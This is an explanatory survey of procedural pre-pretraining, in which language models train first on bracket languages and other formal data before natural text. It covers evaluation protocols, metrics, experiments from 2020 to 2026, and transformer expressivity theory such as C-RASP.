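# Pretraining language models on formal languages and procedural data

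## What procedural pretraining is and how its effect is measured

Procedural pretraining trains a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict the output of a simple computer program, such as strings of balanced brackets, or shuffled lists followed by their sorted copies. It then trains on text that people wrote. The first stage makes up between a fraction of one per cent and about five per cent of the training data, and it contains no words or facts. Several research groups have reported that a model prepared this way learns English, code or mathematics faster than one that starts on text directly. Others have found that the advantage shrinks or disappears under stricter tests. The first stage is most often called pre-pretraining, because it comes before the long run over natural text that the field already calls pretraining.

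One hope for procedural pretraining is that a short run on data such as brackets can replace a long run on text, making training cheaper. Language models need five to six orders of magnitude more text than people do to reach human-level performance, as Hu, Petty and colleagues note in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), and the supply of good text is limited. A program can generate unlimited training data at almost no cost.

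The other hope is that the training data will be easier to inspect and control. Nobody has read all the web text that goes into a large model, whereas a person can read a bracket program in a minute and change its settings. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, object that natural text carries human biases and mixes knowledge with reasoning. They would eventually like to do most of the training on clean synthetic data and add a limited, curated body of text for meaning. To control the complexity of their own data, they measure how far a standard compression program can shrink each sequence and keep those in the range they want. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) automates the adjustment of data-generating programs. A language model rewrites the programs, and the search scores each one by how well a network trained on its output later performs. It is less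 clear whether a readable source makes the finished model easier to predict or control, since nearly all of that model's training data is still text.

### Next-token training and the parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. Training consists of comparing these probabilities with what actually comes next. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, so a token with probability 1 costs nothing and a token with probability 1/4 costs 1.39 in natural-logarithm units (nats), or 2 bits. Averaged over N tokens, the loss is

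L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}),

where θ stands for the model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers in it. After each batch of sequences an algorithm called the optimiser shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L. Nothing in this procedure requires the tokens to be words. It runs unchanged on brackets.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up each token in an embedding table to get a list of numbers, passes these lists through alternating attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, and converts the result into probabilities with an output head. In an attention layer, the model computes how relevant every earlier position is to the current one and takes in a weighted mix of information from them. Several attention heads do this in parallel. In an MLP layer, the model transforms the numbers at each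 position separately. Matching a closing bracket to its opening bracket therefore requires attention, because the two are at different positions. Many researchers think a model's factual knowledge is stored in the MLP layers. Because the two kinds of layer have separate weights, an experimenter can transfer only one kind from the synthetic phase and measure how much of the benefit remains.

### Inductive bias and where it comes from

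Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits its data equally well. For example, suppose a learner has seen only the strings `( )`, `( ( ) )` and `( ( ( ) ) )`. These fit a counting rule, in which some number of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets. They also fit a pairing rule, in which every bracket needs a partner in the right order. Only the pairing rule allows `( ) ( )`, and the learner's data doesn't show which rule is right.

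A neural network's bias has several sources. One is the architecture. Attention gives every position direct access to all earlier ones, which makes some patterns easy to learn and others hard. Another is the initial weights, which are random numbers whose spread affects how fast the optimiser makes progress and where it ends up. A third is earlier training data, which pre-pretraining exploits.

These sources are hard to separate because, once the natural-language phase begins, the earlier data can act only through the weights it left behind. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the synthetic phase as an alternative to random initialisation. A gain might come from structure that the network learned on the synthetic data, or only from starting weights of a more suitable size, which a better random initialisation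 could supply without the synthetic phase. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the random initialisation of the model that skips the synthetic phase, and much of the present dispute concerns the effect of this change.

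### Procedural data, and how to build a bracket string

Synthetic data includes both text written by trained models and the output of explicit algorithms. Jiang and colleagues reserve the term "procedural data" for the second kind. Most synthetic data today is the first kind, such as artificial textbooks that one model generates to train another. Users can read the program that produces procedural data, called the generator, line by line, whereas the wording of a model-written textbook depends on billions of learned weights that no one can read as rules. The textbook also inherits whatever the model that wrote it had absorbed. Lee and colleagues use neural cellular automata (NCAs), which are grids of cells where a small neural network updates each cell by looking at its neighbours. Their output still counts as procedural data because the network's weights are random rather than learned.

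The best-studied generators produce bracket languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, and k-Dyck is the language of properly nested brackets of k types. To write a k-Dyck string, a program keeps a stack, which is a list where items can be added or removed only at the top. The program adds each opening bracket to the stack and can close only the bracket on top, which it then removes. At each step it opens or closes a bracket with equal probability, unless the stack is empty, in which case it must open one. With two types, round and square, the program writes the string `( [ ] )` as follows.

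| Step | Stack before | What happens | Written | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | must open; draws the round type | `(` | 1/2 |
| 2 | `(` | coin gives "open"; draws the square type | `[` | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| 3 | `( [` | coin gives "close"; square is on top | `]` | 1/2 |
| 4 | `(` | coin gives "close"; round is on top | `)` | 1/2 |

Multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives a 1/32 chance that the output begins with exactly these four brackets. A predictor that used the program's exact probabilities would have a total loss of 5 bits on them, and no other predictor can do better on average. Such data is fully specified in the sense that the program fixes the probability of every sequence, whereas no one can write down these probabilities for web text.

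In k-Shuffle Dyck every bracket must still close, but pairs may cross, so the program needs only one counter per bracket type instead of a stack. After `( [` both counters are at 1, so if the coin gives "close", the program draws again to choose between `)` and `]`. It can now write `( [ ) ]`, which k-Dyck forbids, and the probability that a string begins this way is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/64. The nested `( [ ] )` is still allowed and has the same probability. The name comes from an equivalent method, which interleaves k strings of one bracket type each, like the halves of a pack of cards being shuffled.

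If the next token in k-Dyck is a closing bracket, its type must match the most recent unclosed bracket, whereas in k-Shuffle Dyck any open type may close next, so the model has to track which types are still open. Some papers don't distinguish the two languages by name. Stern and colleagues, for example, use "k-Dyck" for the shuffled variant.

The k-Shuffle Dyck program that Hu and colleagues released is about thirty lines long. It opens or closes a bracket with equal probability, forces a closing bracket when 16 are open, and cuts each sequence off at 2,048 tokens. The cutoff leaves some brackets unclosed, but they report no harm from this. The brackets are integers, and with k types, n + k closes opening bracket n. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) give an example with 128 types in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, where 81 opens a pair and 209 closes it. They also point out that one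 of their two tokenizers (programs that cut text into tokens) splits such numbers into separate digits, so the same bracket file produces different training data depending on the tokenizer.

### The two-phase protocol

Most experiments follow a common recipe, which Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) set out in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. A generator produces a corpus, and a model with random weights trains on it for far fewer steps than it will later train on natural language. The natural-language phase then starts from the resulting weights and updates all of them.

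A common budget is 500 training steps on brackets, then 10,000 on text. With the 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step that Riazhskykh and colleagues used, this comes to about 33 million synthetic tokens and 655 million natural ones. Other laboratories use less procedural data. For example, Jiang and colleagues report effects from 2.1 million procedural tokens, 0.3% of the text that followed.

Papers differ in which weights they transfer between the phases. Hu and colleagues transfer all of them. Lee and colleagues keep the body of the network but initialize a new embedding table and output head, because an embedding for a patch of an automaton's grid has no sensible equivalent among English word pieces. Shinnick and colleagues gave their synthetic data the same vocabulary size as their text and kept the embeddings.

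Researchers usually also reset the optimiser. An optimiser stores running averages of past adjustments, and a schedule raises the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, during a warm-up and then lowers it. Discarding the averages and restarting the schedule means that the prepared model and the model it is compared with differ only in their initial weights. The schedule can have odd side effects. For example, Hu and colleagues kept a 1,000-step warm-up for both phases, so the learning rate is still rising when a 500-step synthetic phase ends.

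### Three comparisons and a control

"Does it help?" has no single answer until someone says what the prepared model competes against. Three comparisons are in use.

| Comparison | Held fixed | What varies | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Amount of natural text | Synthetic data comes on top | Whether the synthetic phase adds anything that the text alone did not supply |
| Substitutive | Final loss | Amount of natural text needed to reach it | How much text the synthetic phase can replace |
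| Compute-matched | Total computation | Share that goes to synthetic data | Whether the synthetic phase is a good use of that computation |

An additive gain is the easiest to obtain because the prepared model has had more training. It matters mainly when text is scarce but computing time is plentiful. Even then, the spare computation could be used for further passes over the same text. Stern and colleagues therefore include a setting with only 100 million natural tokens, in which the comparison model repeats its text while the prepared model uses part of the same training budget for synthetic sequences.

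To match compute, Stern and colleagues fix the total number of arithmetic operations, C, and give a fraction α of it to the synthetic phase, with α set to 0, 1, 5 or, in one setting, 10%. In small models, matching operations is different from matching tokens. Bracket vocabularies are tiny, so the output head is smaller and each synthetic token requires fewer operations, which allows some additional steps in the synthetic phase for the same compute. In their largest model the difference was negligible, so they replaced half a billion of the 50 billion text tokens with synthetic ones.

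A model might benefit from any warm-up, whatever the data. To test whether the kind of data matters, researchers run a natural-language control, in which the opening phase uses ordinary text that does not recur later. Yamaguchi and colleagues give the control the same 500 steps as the bracket model, so any difference between the two must come from the data rather than from extra optimisation. Hu and colleagues add controls that open with random strings.

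The natural-language control can be unfair in a way that makes the synthetic data look better than it is. The control has usually followed the full protocol, with the optimiser reset halfway, although a run that trains on text throughout doesn't need a reset. Stern and colleagues found that the reset worsened the control's final loss, and they recommend training the control under one continuous schedule. Chance can also have this effect: Riazhskykh and colleagues trained each of their set-ups three times from different random seeds, and in many of them some runs gained and others lost.

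### Reading the numbers

For the substitutive comparison Hu and colleagues borrow a measure from economics, the marginal rate of substitution. Their worked example is hypothetical. A model trained on text alone reaches a certain loss after 10,000 steps. A model that first takes 500 steps on a formal language reaches the same loss after 6,000 steps of text. The synthetic steps have replaced 4,000 text steps, so the rate is

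(10,000 − 6,000) / 500 = 8.

Each synthetic step replaced eight ordinary ones. The total fell from 10,000 steps to 6,500, a reduction of 1 − 6,500/10,000 = 35%. Lee and colleagues express this kind of result as a speed ratio, which here would be 10,000/6,500, or about 1.5.

The rate depends on how long the synthetic phase lasts. If replacing the same 4,000 text steps had taken 2,000 synthetic steps, the rate would be 2 and the saving 20%. At 4,000 synthetic steps, the rate would be 1 and there would be no saving. A rate well above 1 implies that synthetic pretraining helps even at equal total compute, provided both kinds of step use about the same compute. The result also depends on how well the text-only baseline was tuned. If better settings would have let the text-only model reach that loss in 6,500 steps, the saving is zero.

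The same result can look very different when expressed as a percentage of loss, perplexity or tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens. Because of the exponential, a small relative change in loss becomes a larger one in perplexity. If a loss of 3.4 nats falls by 0.6% to 3.3796, perplexity falls by 2%, from 29.96 to 29.36. For small changes, the percentage change in perplexity is approximately the percentage change in loss times the loss itself, here 0.6 × 3.4.

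The token saving can be even larger, because loss falls so slowly late in training that a tiny reduction can take thousands of steps. Stern and colleagues estimate that procedural pretraining lowered loss by about 0.6% and perplexity by about 2% in Hu and colleagues' largest experiment, for which the headline figure was a 33% token saving.

Perplexity also has the drawback of depending on the tokenizer. A tokenizer that cuts text into small pieces gives the model many easy predictions, and one that cuts it into large pieces gives fewer and harder ones. Many papers therefore report bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text, or equivalently the loss per token in bits divided by the average number of bytes per token. *Parameter Golf* (2026) reports about 2.4 bytes per token for a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 for one of 8,192. At 3.7 bytes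 per token, the loss of 3.4 nats is 1.326 bits per byte, and the 0.6% improvement lowers it to 1.318. Bits per byte are proportional to the loss, while perplexity grows exponentially with it, so the same improvement may appear as 2% in a paper that reports perplexity and 0.6% in one that reports bits per byte.

Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although several papers describe it as independent. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* by scoring untrained models that give every token the same probability. These models have learned nothing, so they should all score the same, but on English web text those with a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens score best. The measure is reliable for comparing runs that share a tokenizer, as runs within a single pre-pretraining study normally do, but less reliable for comparing results across studies.

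### Two tests of what the model has learned

A lower average loss does not show what improved. Two tests recur in this literature because they measure abilities that training on brackets might strengthen.

*BLiMP* (2019), the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, tests English grammar. A program generated its 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs from templates that linguists wrote, covering twelve kinds of grammatical phenomenon. Each pair contains an acceptable sentence and a nearly identical unacceptable one, such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", or "Diane watched Alan" and "Diane screamed Alan". The model passes an item if it assigns the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50%. The score can vary quite independently of the loss. Schaeffer and Koyejo found a correlation of only 0.02 between BLiMP accuracy and bits per byte on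 BLiMP's acceptable sentences, across models that had the same layers and training documents but different tokenizers.

Verbatim retrieval tests a model's memory of earlier input. In one passage, Mary writes down a list of words (window, door, roof), goes to a meeting, has a cup of coffee and reads the list again. A model that has learned the pattern should predict the repeated words well. The score is a loss, so lower is better. Yamaguchi and colleagues average it over the whole passage, including sentences that can't be copied from earlier text, which probably makes the differences between models smaller.

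A BLiMP item can be decided from a single short sentence, whereas verbatim retrieval requires the model to find and copy text from many tokens back, much as it must look back for the open brackets before it can close one. If models learn something like grammar from brackets, BLiMP scores should rise, but if they learn to look things up in their own input, retrieval should improve instead. Both tests may also miss important effects. Shinnick and colleagues first trained small models on sequences of stack operations and found that, after fine-tuning on questions that require several linked steps, the models answered such questions better, although their perplexity on ordinary text had not improved.

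## Early transfer experiments, 2020 to 2023

Researchers ran the first experiments of this kind to study what a learner must already be able to do before it can learn a human language from examples. This question came from linguistics and had little to do with making training cheaper. An experimenter can control everything a neural network learns before it is trained on its first sentence, which is impossible with a child's brain. The networks were small, with at most a little over 100 million weights, and many of the runs fitted on a single graphics card.

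### Freezing the network and refitting the words

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, trained a model on one kind of data, froze most of it, and measured how well the frozen part worked for a language it had not been trained on. They used an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design than the transformer. An LSTM processes a sequence one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. For example, they trained the LSTM on Java code, froze its layers, and then trained only the word embeddings on Spanish. They scored each model by its perplexity on held-out Spanish text.

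Freezing the LSTM layers separates structure from vocabulary. A word's embedding is the same wherever the word appears, so it can store facts about that word, such as how common it is or whether it is a verb, but not how one word in a sentence affects another. Any information about relations between words in the finished model must therefore come from the LSTM layers, which were trained on the earlier data. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky also gave each language its own token numbers, so "Chile" in English and "Chile" in Spanish were unrelated symbols.

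| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally likely | 514 |
| Random words at Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs | 171 |
| Pairs that may cross | 170 |
| Java code | 139 |
| Eleven other human languages | 61 (Portuguese) to 118 (Turkish) |
| Spanish | 52 |

Correct word frequencies lowered perplexity by only about 20 points. Pretraining on music lowered it much further, although the music corpus had a vocabulary of 310 tokens, had no surface resemblance to Spanish, and was less than a quarter the size of the random corpora.

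Music and code combine many kinds of structure, so Papadimitriou and Jurafsky wrote two generators to isolate one of them. The first produces nested pairs with a stack, much like the k-Dyck program, except that the same integer opens and closes a pair, as in `7 31 31 7`. The second picks an integer and writes it twice, at a distance sampled from those between grammatically linked words in Spanish, and its pairs can cross freely.

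Papadimitriou and Jurafsky expected the nested pairs to do better. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch had proposed in 2002 that the core of the human language faculty might be recursion, the ability to place a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind, and nested pairs have this recursive structure and nothing else. But the crossing pairs worked equally well. The program that produces them differs from the random-word program only in writing each word twice, and that change lowered perplexity by 323 points. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky concluded that the ability to look back at one relevant earlier token is about as useful to an LSTM as the ability to handle a stack, not that the LSTM had failed to learn nesting.

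Pretraining on nested pairs closed slightly under half of the gap in loss between pretraining on random words and on Spanish itself. Every human language in the study, including Turkish and Japanese, prepared the LSTM for Spanish better than any non-linguistic source did, with corpora the same size as the bracket corpora. The experiment ranks kinds of structure and gives no reason to prefer brackets to more text.

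The random-word baseline also makes the gains look larger than they are. *Pretraining with Artificial Language* (Ri and Tsuruoka, 2022) added a comparison that the 2020 study lacked, a frozen network with random, untrained weights. It did better than networks trained on random words, especially among the LSTMs. When words are independent of each other, earlier words don't help predict later ones, so the network learns to ignore them. Ri and Tsuruoka confirmed this by training simple classifiers to identify earlier tokens from the network's output. The classifiers recovered less from the networks trained on random words than from the untrained ones. Some of the 323 points may therefore reflect damage from training the LSTM on random words.

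### Nested or crossing pairs

Ri and Tsuruoka repeated the bracket comparison with LSTMs and three-layer transformers, but refitted the embeddings on English. When both members of a pair were the same token, neither nested nor crossing pairs gave consistently better results. They then used different tokens for opening and closing, as real brackets do, and the transformer reached a perplexity of 160.6 with nested pairs and 175.7 with crossing pairs. Nested pairs also gave better results on dependency parsing, working out which word in a sentence depends on which.

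They justified the change by saying that grammatical links usually hold between different words, such as "I" and "am". The change may also matter because a network can predict the second of two identical tokens by copying the first, but with different tokens it has to learn which closing token belongs to which opening one.

A year later, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) found the reverse ranking in *Injecting structural hints*. They moved to a transformer the size of GPT-2 small and no longer froze it. They trained it on a billion tokens of a formal language and then on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese or Basque. Opening and closing tokens differed, and the distances between paired tokens in the crossing language matched those in the nested one. In all three human languages, crossing pairs gave the best results, followed by nested pairs, blocks of ten random tokens that repeat once, and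 plain random tokens.

They also mixed the two bracket languages. Perplexity improved by an average of 5 points over pure nesting when 1% of the opening tokens in a nested corpus followed the crossing rule, and by 9 points when 10% did. This fits a common view among linguists that human grammar is mostly nested with a few crossing links, as in Swiss German, where a series of nouns can precede the series of verbs they belong to. That view fits less well with the finding that crossing pairs alone beat nested pairs alone.

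A third experiment tested the effect of word frequencies. In human languages, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank (Zipf's law), so a few words are very common and most are rare. Random tokens with this distribution prepared the model better than equally frequent ones, even though none of the 500 tokens corresponded to any word in the later text. Combining this distribution with brackets helped in some cases and hurt in others.

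The 2022 and 2023 results on nesting don't strictly contradict each other, because the experiments differ too much. Ri and Tsuruoka placed crossing pairs at random within a sentence, without matching distances, and they froze their networks during the English phase, so training on English could not correct an unhelpful bias. Hu and colleagues later compared the two bracket languages again, with a natural-language control, and crossing brackets performed better. The 2023 study had no such control. Its only comparison model trained on text was the released GPT-2 with scrambled embeddings, which had been trained on far more data than any of the other models.

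### Fine-tuning the whole network

The usual procedure around 2020 was fine-tuning, in which training on the final task can change every weight, rather than freezing a pretrained model and refitting only its vocabulary. Chiang and Lee (2020), in *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language*, used fine-tuning to test artificial data. They pretrained a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens from the context on both sides, and fine-tuned it on GLUE, a collection of English tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

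Without pretraining, the model averaged 0.54. Pretraining on nested pairs raised this to 0.66, compared with 0.67 for Kannada and 0.72 for English. Java, the best non-linguistic source for the frozen LSTM, reached only 0.56, less than random tokens did. The exact order is uncertain because the Java corpus was smaller than the bracket corpus and each figure comes from a single random seed. Still, the Java result suggests that a source that helps under one experimental design may have almost no effect under another.

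*On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2021), a larger follow-up, used 100 million tokens for every artificial source and averaged results over three fine-tuning seeds. It found no benefit from nesting. Pretraining on pairs that could cross raised the average GLUE score by 14.5 points, compared with 12.0 for nested pairs, 14.7 for Kannada and 20.5 for English. The distance between members of a pair mattered more, and the gain fell to 7.2 points when they had to be adjacent.

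Another generator, which uses no pairs, gave a similar pattern. It takes N consecutive integers, scrambles them, and moves on to a new block, so a model can narrow down a hidden integer only by looking at the rest of its block. Blocks of 4 gave 4.7 points and blocks of 64 gave 12.4. The benefit seems to come from practice at gathering information from far away in the sequence, whatever form the information takes.

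These gains were uneven across tasks. About two thirds of the 14.5-point gain came from one of the six tasks, rating how similar two sentences are, while the score for classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell slightly. The similarity task also accounted for a little over half of the gain from English pretraining. A model first trained to match identical tokens is well prepared to detect that two sentences share words.

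Chiang and Lee found direct evidence of such a shortcut. In one GLUE task, a model is given a question and a sentence and must decide whether the sentence answers the question. They made an adversarial version by supplying the same question twice, so the correct response is always no. The model pretrained on nested pairs had scored 79.4% on the original task, 17 points more than without pretraining, but it scored 1.0% on the adversarial version. On that version, the model pretrained on English scored 64.8% and the one pretrained on Kannada scored 8.6%, so the models that failed probably lacked knowledge of English rather than of human language in general.

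### Substitution exercises for theorem proving

Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *LIME*, chose a target closer to symbol manipulation. Their generator makes up a rule such as `A + B = B + A`, a substitution such as A → `x * y` and B → `z`, and the result, `x * y + z = z + x * y`. The model receives two of the three and must write the third. Wu and colleagues named the three tasks deduction, abduction and induction, after the philosopher Charles Peirce's three types of reasoning. The generator redraws the symbols for every example, so memorising them doesn't help.

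Two hours of synthetic pretraining on one graphics card improved later training on formal proofs. Accuracy rose from 20.4% to 26.9% on IsarStep, where a model fills in a missing step of a proof, and from 15.8% to 29.8% on predicting the next lemma in proofs written for the Lean proof assistant. The gain was about two percentage points on MetaMath, a system whose proof steps are tiny and more predictable. The synthetic phase took 2.5% as much computation as the IsarStep training that followed.

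The model probably did not learn Peirce's three kinds of reasoning. Wu and colleagues treat them only as inspiration, and a further task that imitated rewriting steps in proofs also worked well. All three exercises require the model to find a symbol's counterpart elsewhere in the input and copy the correct string into place, and formal proofs constantly require the same.

*LIME* also reports a comparison with human-written data, in which pretraining on English-to-German translation, with 40 times the computation, lowered IsarStep accuracy to 17.2%. This is weak evidence against pretraining on text in general, since translation is a narrow task and differs from ordinary language modelling.

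The two lines of work also produced different results on embeddings. Wu and colleagues discarded the embeddings learned from synthetic data before fine-tuning, and keeping them made almost no difference. When Chiang and Lee replaced their pretrained embeddings with random ones, the whole benefit of pretraining disappeared. The amount of fine-tuning data may explain the difference. IsarStep has 820,000 examples for learning new embeddings, while the smallest GLUE tasks have only a few thousand.

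### How much of the benefit is copying

Summarisation experiments showed most clearly what the synthetic phase teaches. In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) built documents from 5,000 three-letter strings chosen at random. They generated "summaries" with 21 simple operations, such as copying the first sentence or every sentence that contains a keyword. Their model had the architecture of T5-small, a Google model in which one half processes the input and the other writes the output. They scored its summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a human reference.

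On two benchmarks with long summaries, one of news articles and one of basketball reports, pretraining on nonsense data gave on average 95% of the improvement from T5's ordinary pretraining. On two benchmarks with short summaries, it gave 37%. Krishna and colleagues also pretrained on the same tasks using real Wikipedia text. This did no better than nonsense data on news articles (34.1 against 35.2), but it did clearly better on film reviews.

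Two further results point to copying. In one of the older exercises, the model receives a document with its sentences shuffled and must write it out in the right order. Pretraining on this raised the news score from 9.9 to 28.6. When the model had to output only the order, as a list of numbers, the news score was 7.2, lower than with no pretraining. The other result comes from an older type of summariser with a built-in mechanism for copying words from its input. It scored 29.7 without pretraining, and the nonsense data added almost nothing. A long news summary reuses much of the article, so a network that can already copy has a large advantage over one that must learn to copy from 10,000 examples.

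Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, put these methods side by side. They fine-tuned T5-small on six tasks: summarisation, reading comprehension, two kinds of query translation, Java-to-C# translation and the prediction of chemical reactants. For each task they computed

share of benefit = (score − score from random weights) / (score of T5 − score from random weights)

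and averaged the six results. On summarisation, random weights scored 18.9 and the fully pretrained model 35.8. A model at 32.8 therefore has 13.9/16.9, or 82%, of the benefit.

| First phase | Training steps | Average share of T5's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 10,000 | 77% |
| LIME | 30,000 | 67% |
| Set | 10,000 | 65% |
| Nested brackets | 165,000 | 49% |
| Nonsense summaries | 5,000 | 47% |
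| Copying | 5,000 | 46% |
| Random weights with Set's statistics | 0 | 39% |

In the Set task, a model learns to delete repeated symbols, so that `a a c b a b` becomes `a c b`. Pretraining on Set worked nearly as well as LIME, though Set involves no rules or substitutions. Simple copying did about as well as brackets or the 21 summarising operations, so most of the gain evidently did not come from the more elaborate designs. Yamaguchi and colleagues included Set in their 2026 study of larger models.

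The earlier studies mostly lacked the comparison in the Wikipedia row. With 10,000 steps of pretraining, against T5's 524,000, Set gave 65% and ordinary text gave 77%. Text also beat every synthetic task on code translation and chemistry, where English should matter least. Wu, Li and Liang concluded that they had no evidence for the computational savings claimed for synthetic pretraining. This doesn't rule out a benefit from training on brackets first and text afterwards, because none of their models did both before fine-tuning.

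The last row of the table shows how much of the gain may come only from better-sized starting weights. Wu, Li and Liang recorded the mean and spread of each group of weights in a Set-trained model, then drew random weights with the same mean and spread. This erased anything the model had learned about sequences, but 39 of Set's 65 percentage points remained.

They traced part of the effect to the layer norms before the attention layers, which rescale the numbers that attention operates on. In T5, the layer norms' scaling factors normally start at 1.0, and synthetic pretraining had pushed most of them below 0.4. Setting them all to 0.2 by hand, with no pretraining, raised the summarisation score from 18.9 to 28.2, compared with 27.1 after pretraining on nested brackets. The same change did not improve code translation.

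## Experiments with formal grammars

By 2023 several groups had shown that pretraining on bracket languages can help a network learn English, but they disagreed about which bracket language works best, and nobody had a rule for predicting it. In 2025 Hu and colleagues proposed a rule that combines two classifications of formal languages. The older one, from linguistics, ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. The newer one, from complexity theory, ranks them by what a transformer can compute.

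### The Chomsky hierarchy

In the 1950s Noam Chomsky described a series of language classes, each containing the one before it. A machine can recognise a regular language with a fixed number of internal states. To check that a string alternates `a` and `b`, for example, it only has to store the last letter. A context-free language may also require a stack that can grow without limit, like the one in the k-Dyck program. A context-sensitive language may require a working memory that is as long as the input and that the machine can read and rewrite in any order.

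English is not a regular language because clauses can nest inside other clauses. In "the rat the cat chased escaped", the first noun belongs with the last verb, and another clause after "cat" would add another noun-verb pair left open. A machine with a fixed number of states can track only a limited number of open pairs. Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved in 1959 that every context-free language can be derived from k-Dyck by filtering with a regular language and translating symbols, so k-Dyck is the standard model of nesting.

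k-Shuffle Dyck is beyond context-free languages as soon as it has two bracket types. In `( ( [ [ ) ) ] ]`, both round brackets lie under the square ones when the first `)` arrives, and a machine with one stack can't reach them without discarding what is on top. The crossing nouns and verbs of Swiss German pose the same problem, which is why linguists place human language slightly above the context-free level.

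The Chomsky hierarchy, however, is a poor guide to what transformers can learn. They can learn some context-free languages but fail on some regular ones, which the hierarchy classes as simpler.

### What a transformer can compute

Theorists describe what transformers can do by translating between networks and logical formulas. A formula of first-order logic can state that some position in a string, or every position, holds a certain symbol. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) notes that this logic covers simplified transformers with "hard" attention, which selects positions outright, but is too weak for the "soft" attention of real models. Soft attention averages over many positions, so it can measure proportions. First-order logic with majority, or FO(M), therefore adds statements of the form "this condition holds at a majority of positions". These statements can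 be used to express exact counts, such as "the string contains exactly three a's".

William Merrill, a co-author of Hu's study, and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) that any transformer of a realistic kind can be rewritten as a sentence of FO(M). FO(M) is therefore an upper bound, meaning that no such transformer can recognise a language that FO(M) can't define. The reverse doesn't follow, because some FO(M) sentences may correspond to no transformer.

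A lower bound requires languages that some transformer can certainly recognise. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, provided such a bound with C-RASP, a small programming language. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet a condition; add, subtract and compare these counts; and combine the results with "and" and "not". Each condition may refer to only one position.

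An attention head that gives equal weight to every position so far computes an average, which can be used to count. If closing brackets have the value 1 and everything else has the value 0, the average at position i is the number of closing brackets divided by i + 1, where the extra 1 is for the start marker. Two averages at the same position have the same denominator, so comparing them is the same as comparing counts. Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program compiles into a transformer with ordinary soft attention that works on inputs of any length.

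### Counting one type of bracket, and several

Their program for 1-Dyck, the language of balanced brackets of a single type, has seven lines. The table shows the program's run on `( ) ) (`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not balanced.

| Line of the program | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
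| Violation: more closing than opening | no | no | yes | no |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Matched: no violations so far | yes | yes | no | no |
| Balanced: equal numbers | no | yes | no | yes |
| Accept: matched and balanced | no | yes | no | no |

The last line at the last position shows whether the program accepts the string. Here the program rejects it because the third bracket is a closing bracket with no matching opening bracket. The second column shows that the program would have accepted `( )`.

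Although k-Shuffle Dyck is context-sensitive, C-RASP can define it by running one copy of this program for each bracket type and accepting only if every copy accepts.

Recognizing k-Dyck with two or more bracket types takes more than counting. The strings `( [` and `[ (` contain the same brackets, but the next closing bracket must be `]` in the first and `)` in the second. An FO(M) program can handle this by computing the nesting depth at every position, comparing depths at two positions to find each closing bracket's partner, and checking that the types match. C-RASP cannot compare depths at two positions.

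To prove that no better C-RASP program exists, Hu and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who each see half of a string. If Alice's half is 20 opening brackets of two types, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. Each needs a different ending, so she must send Bob 20 bits before he can check his half. For any language in C-RASP, Alice can send a fixed number of counts, so her message only needs to grow with the logarithm of the string's length. For the brackets, the number of bits she must send grows in proportion to the length, which eventually exceeds any logarithmic limit.

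The two kinds of bracket language differ less in the training data than in theory, because their formal classifications assume unlimited depth and Hu's generator never leaves more than 16 brackets open. With 64 bracket types, recording 16 nested brackets in order takes 96 bits (16 × log₂ 64), and recording only how many of each type are open takes about 54. Since both numbers are finite, a very large finite-state machine could recognise either kind of string.

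### The expressivity hypothesis

Hu and colleagues' expressivity hypothesis holds that a formal language should be hierarchically structured, meaning context-free or context-sensitive, and definable in C-RASP to give a model a helpful inductive bias. The first condition reflects the structure of human language. The second concerns learnability, since earlier work had linked definability in C-RASP to whether transformers trained on short strings also succeed on longer ones. Hu and colleagues reasoned that a model is more likely to reuse a mechanism it has learned robustly.

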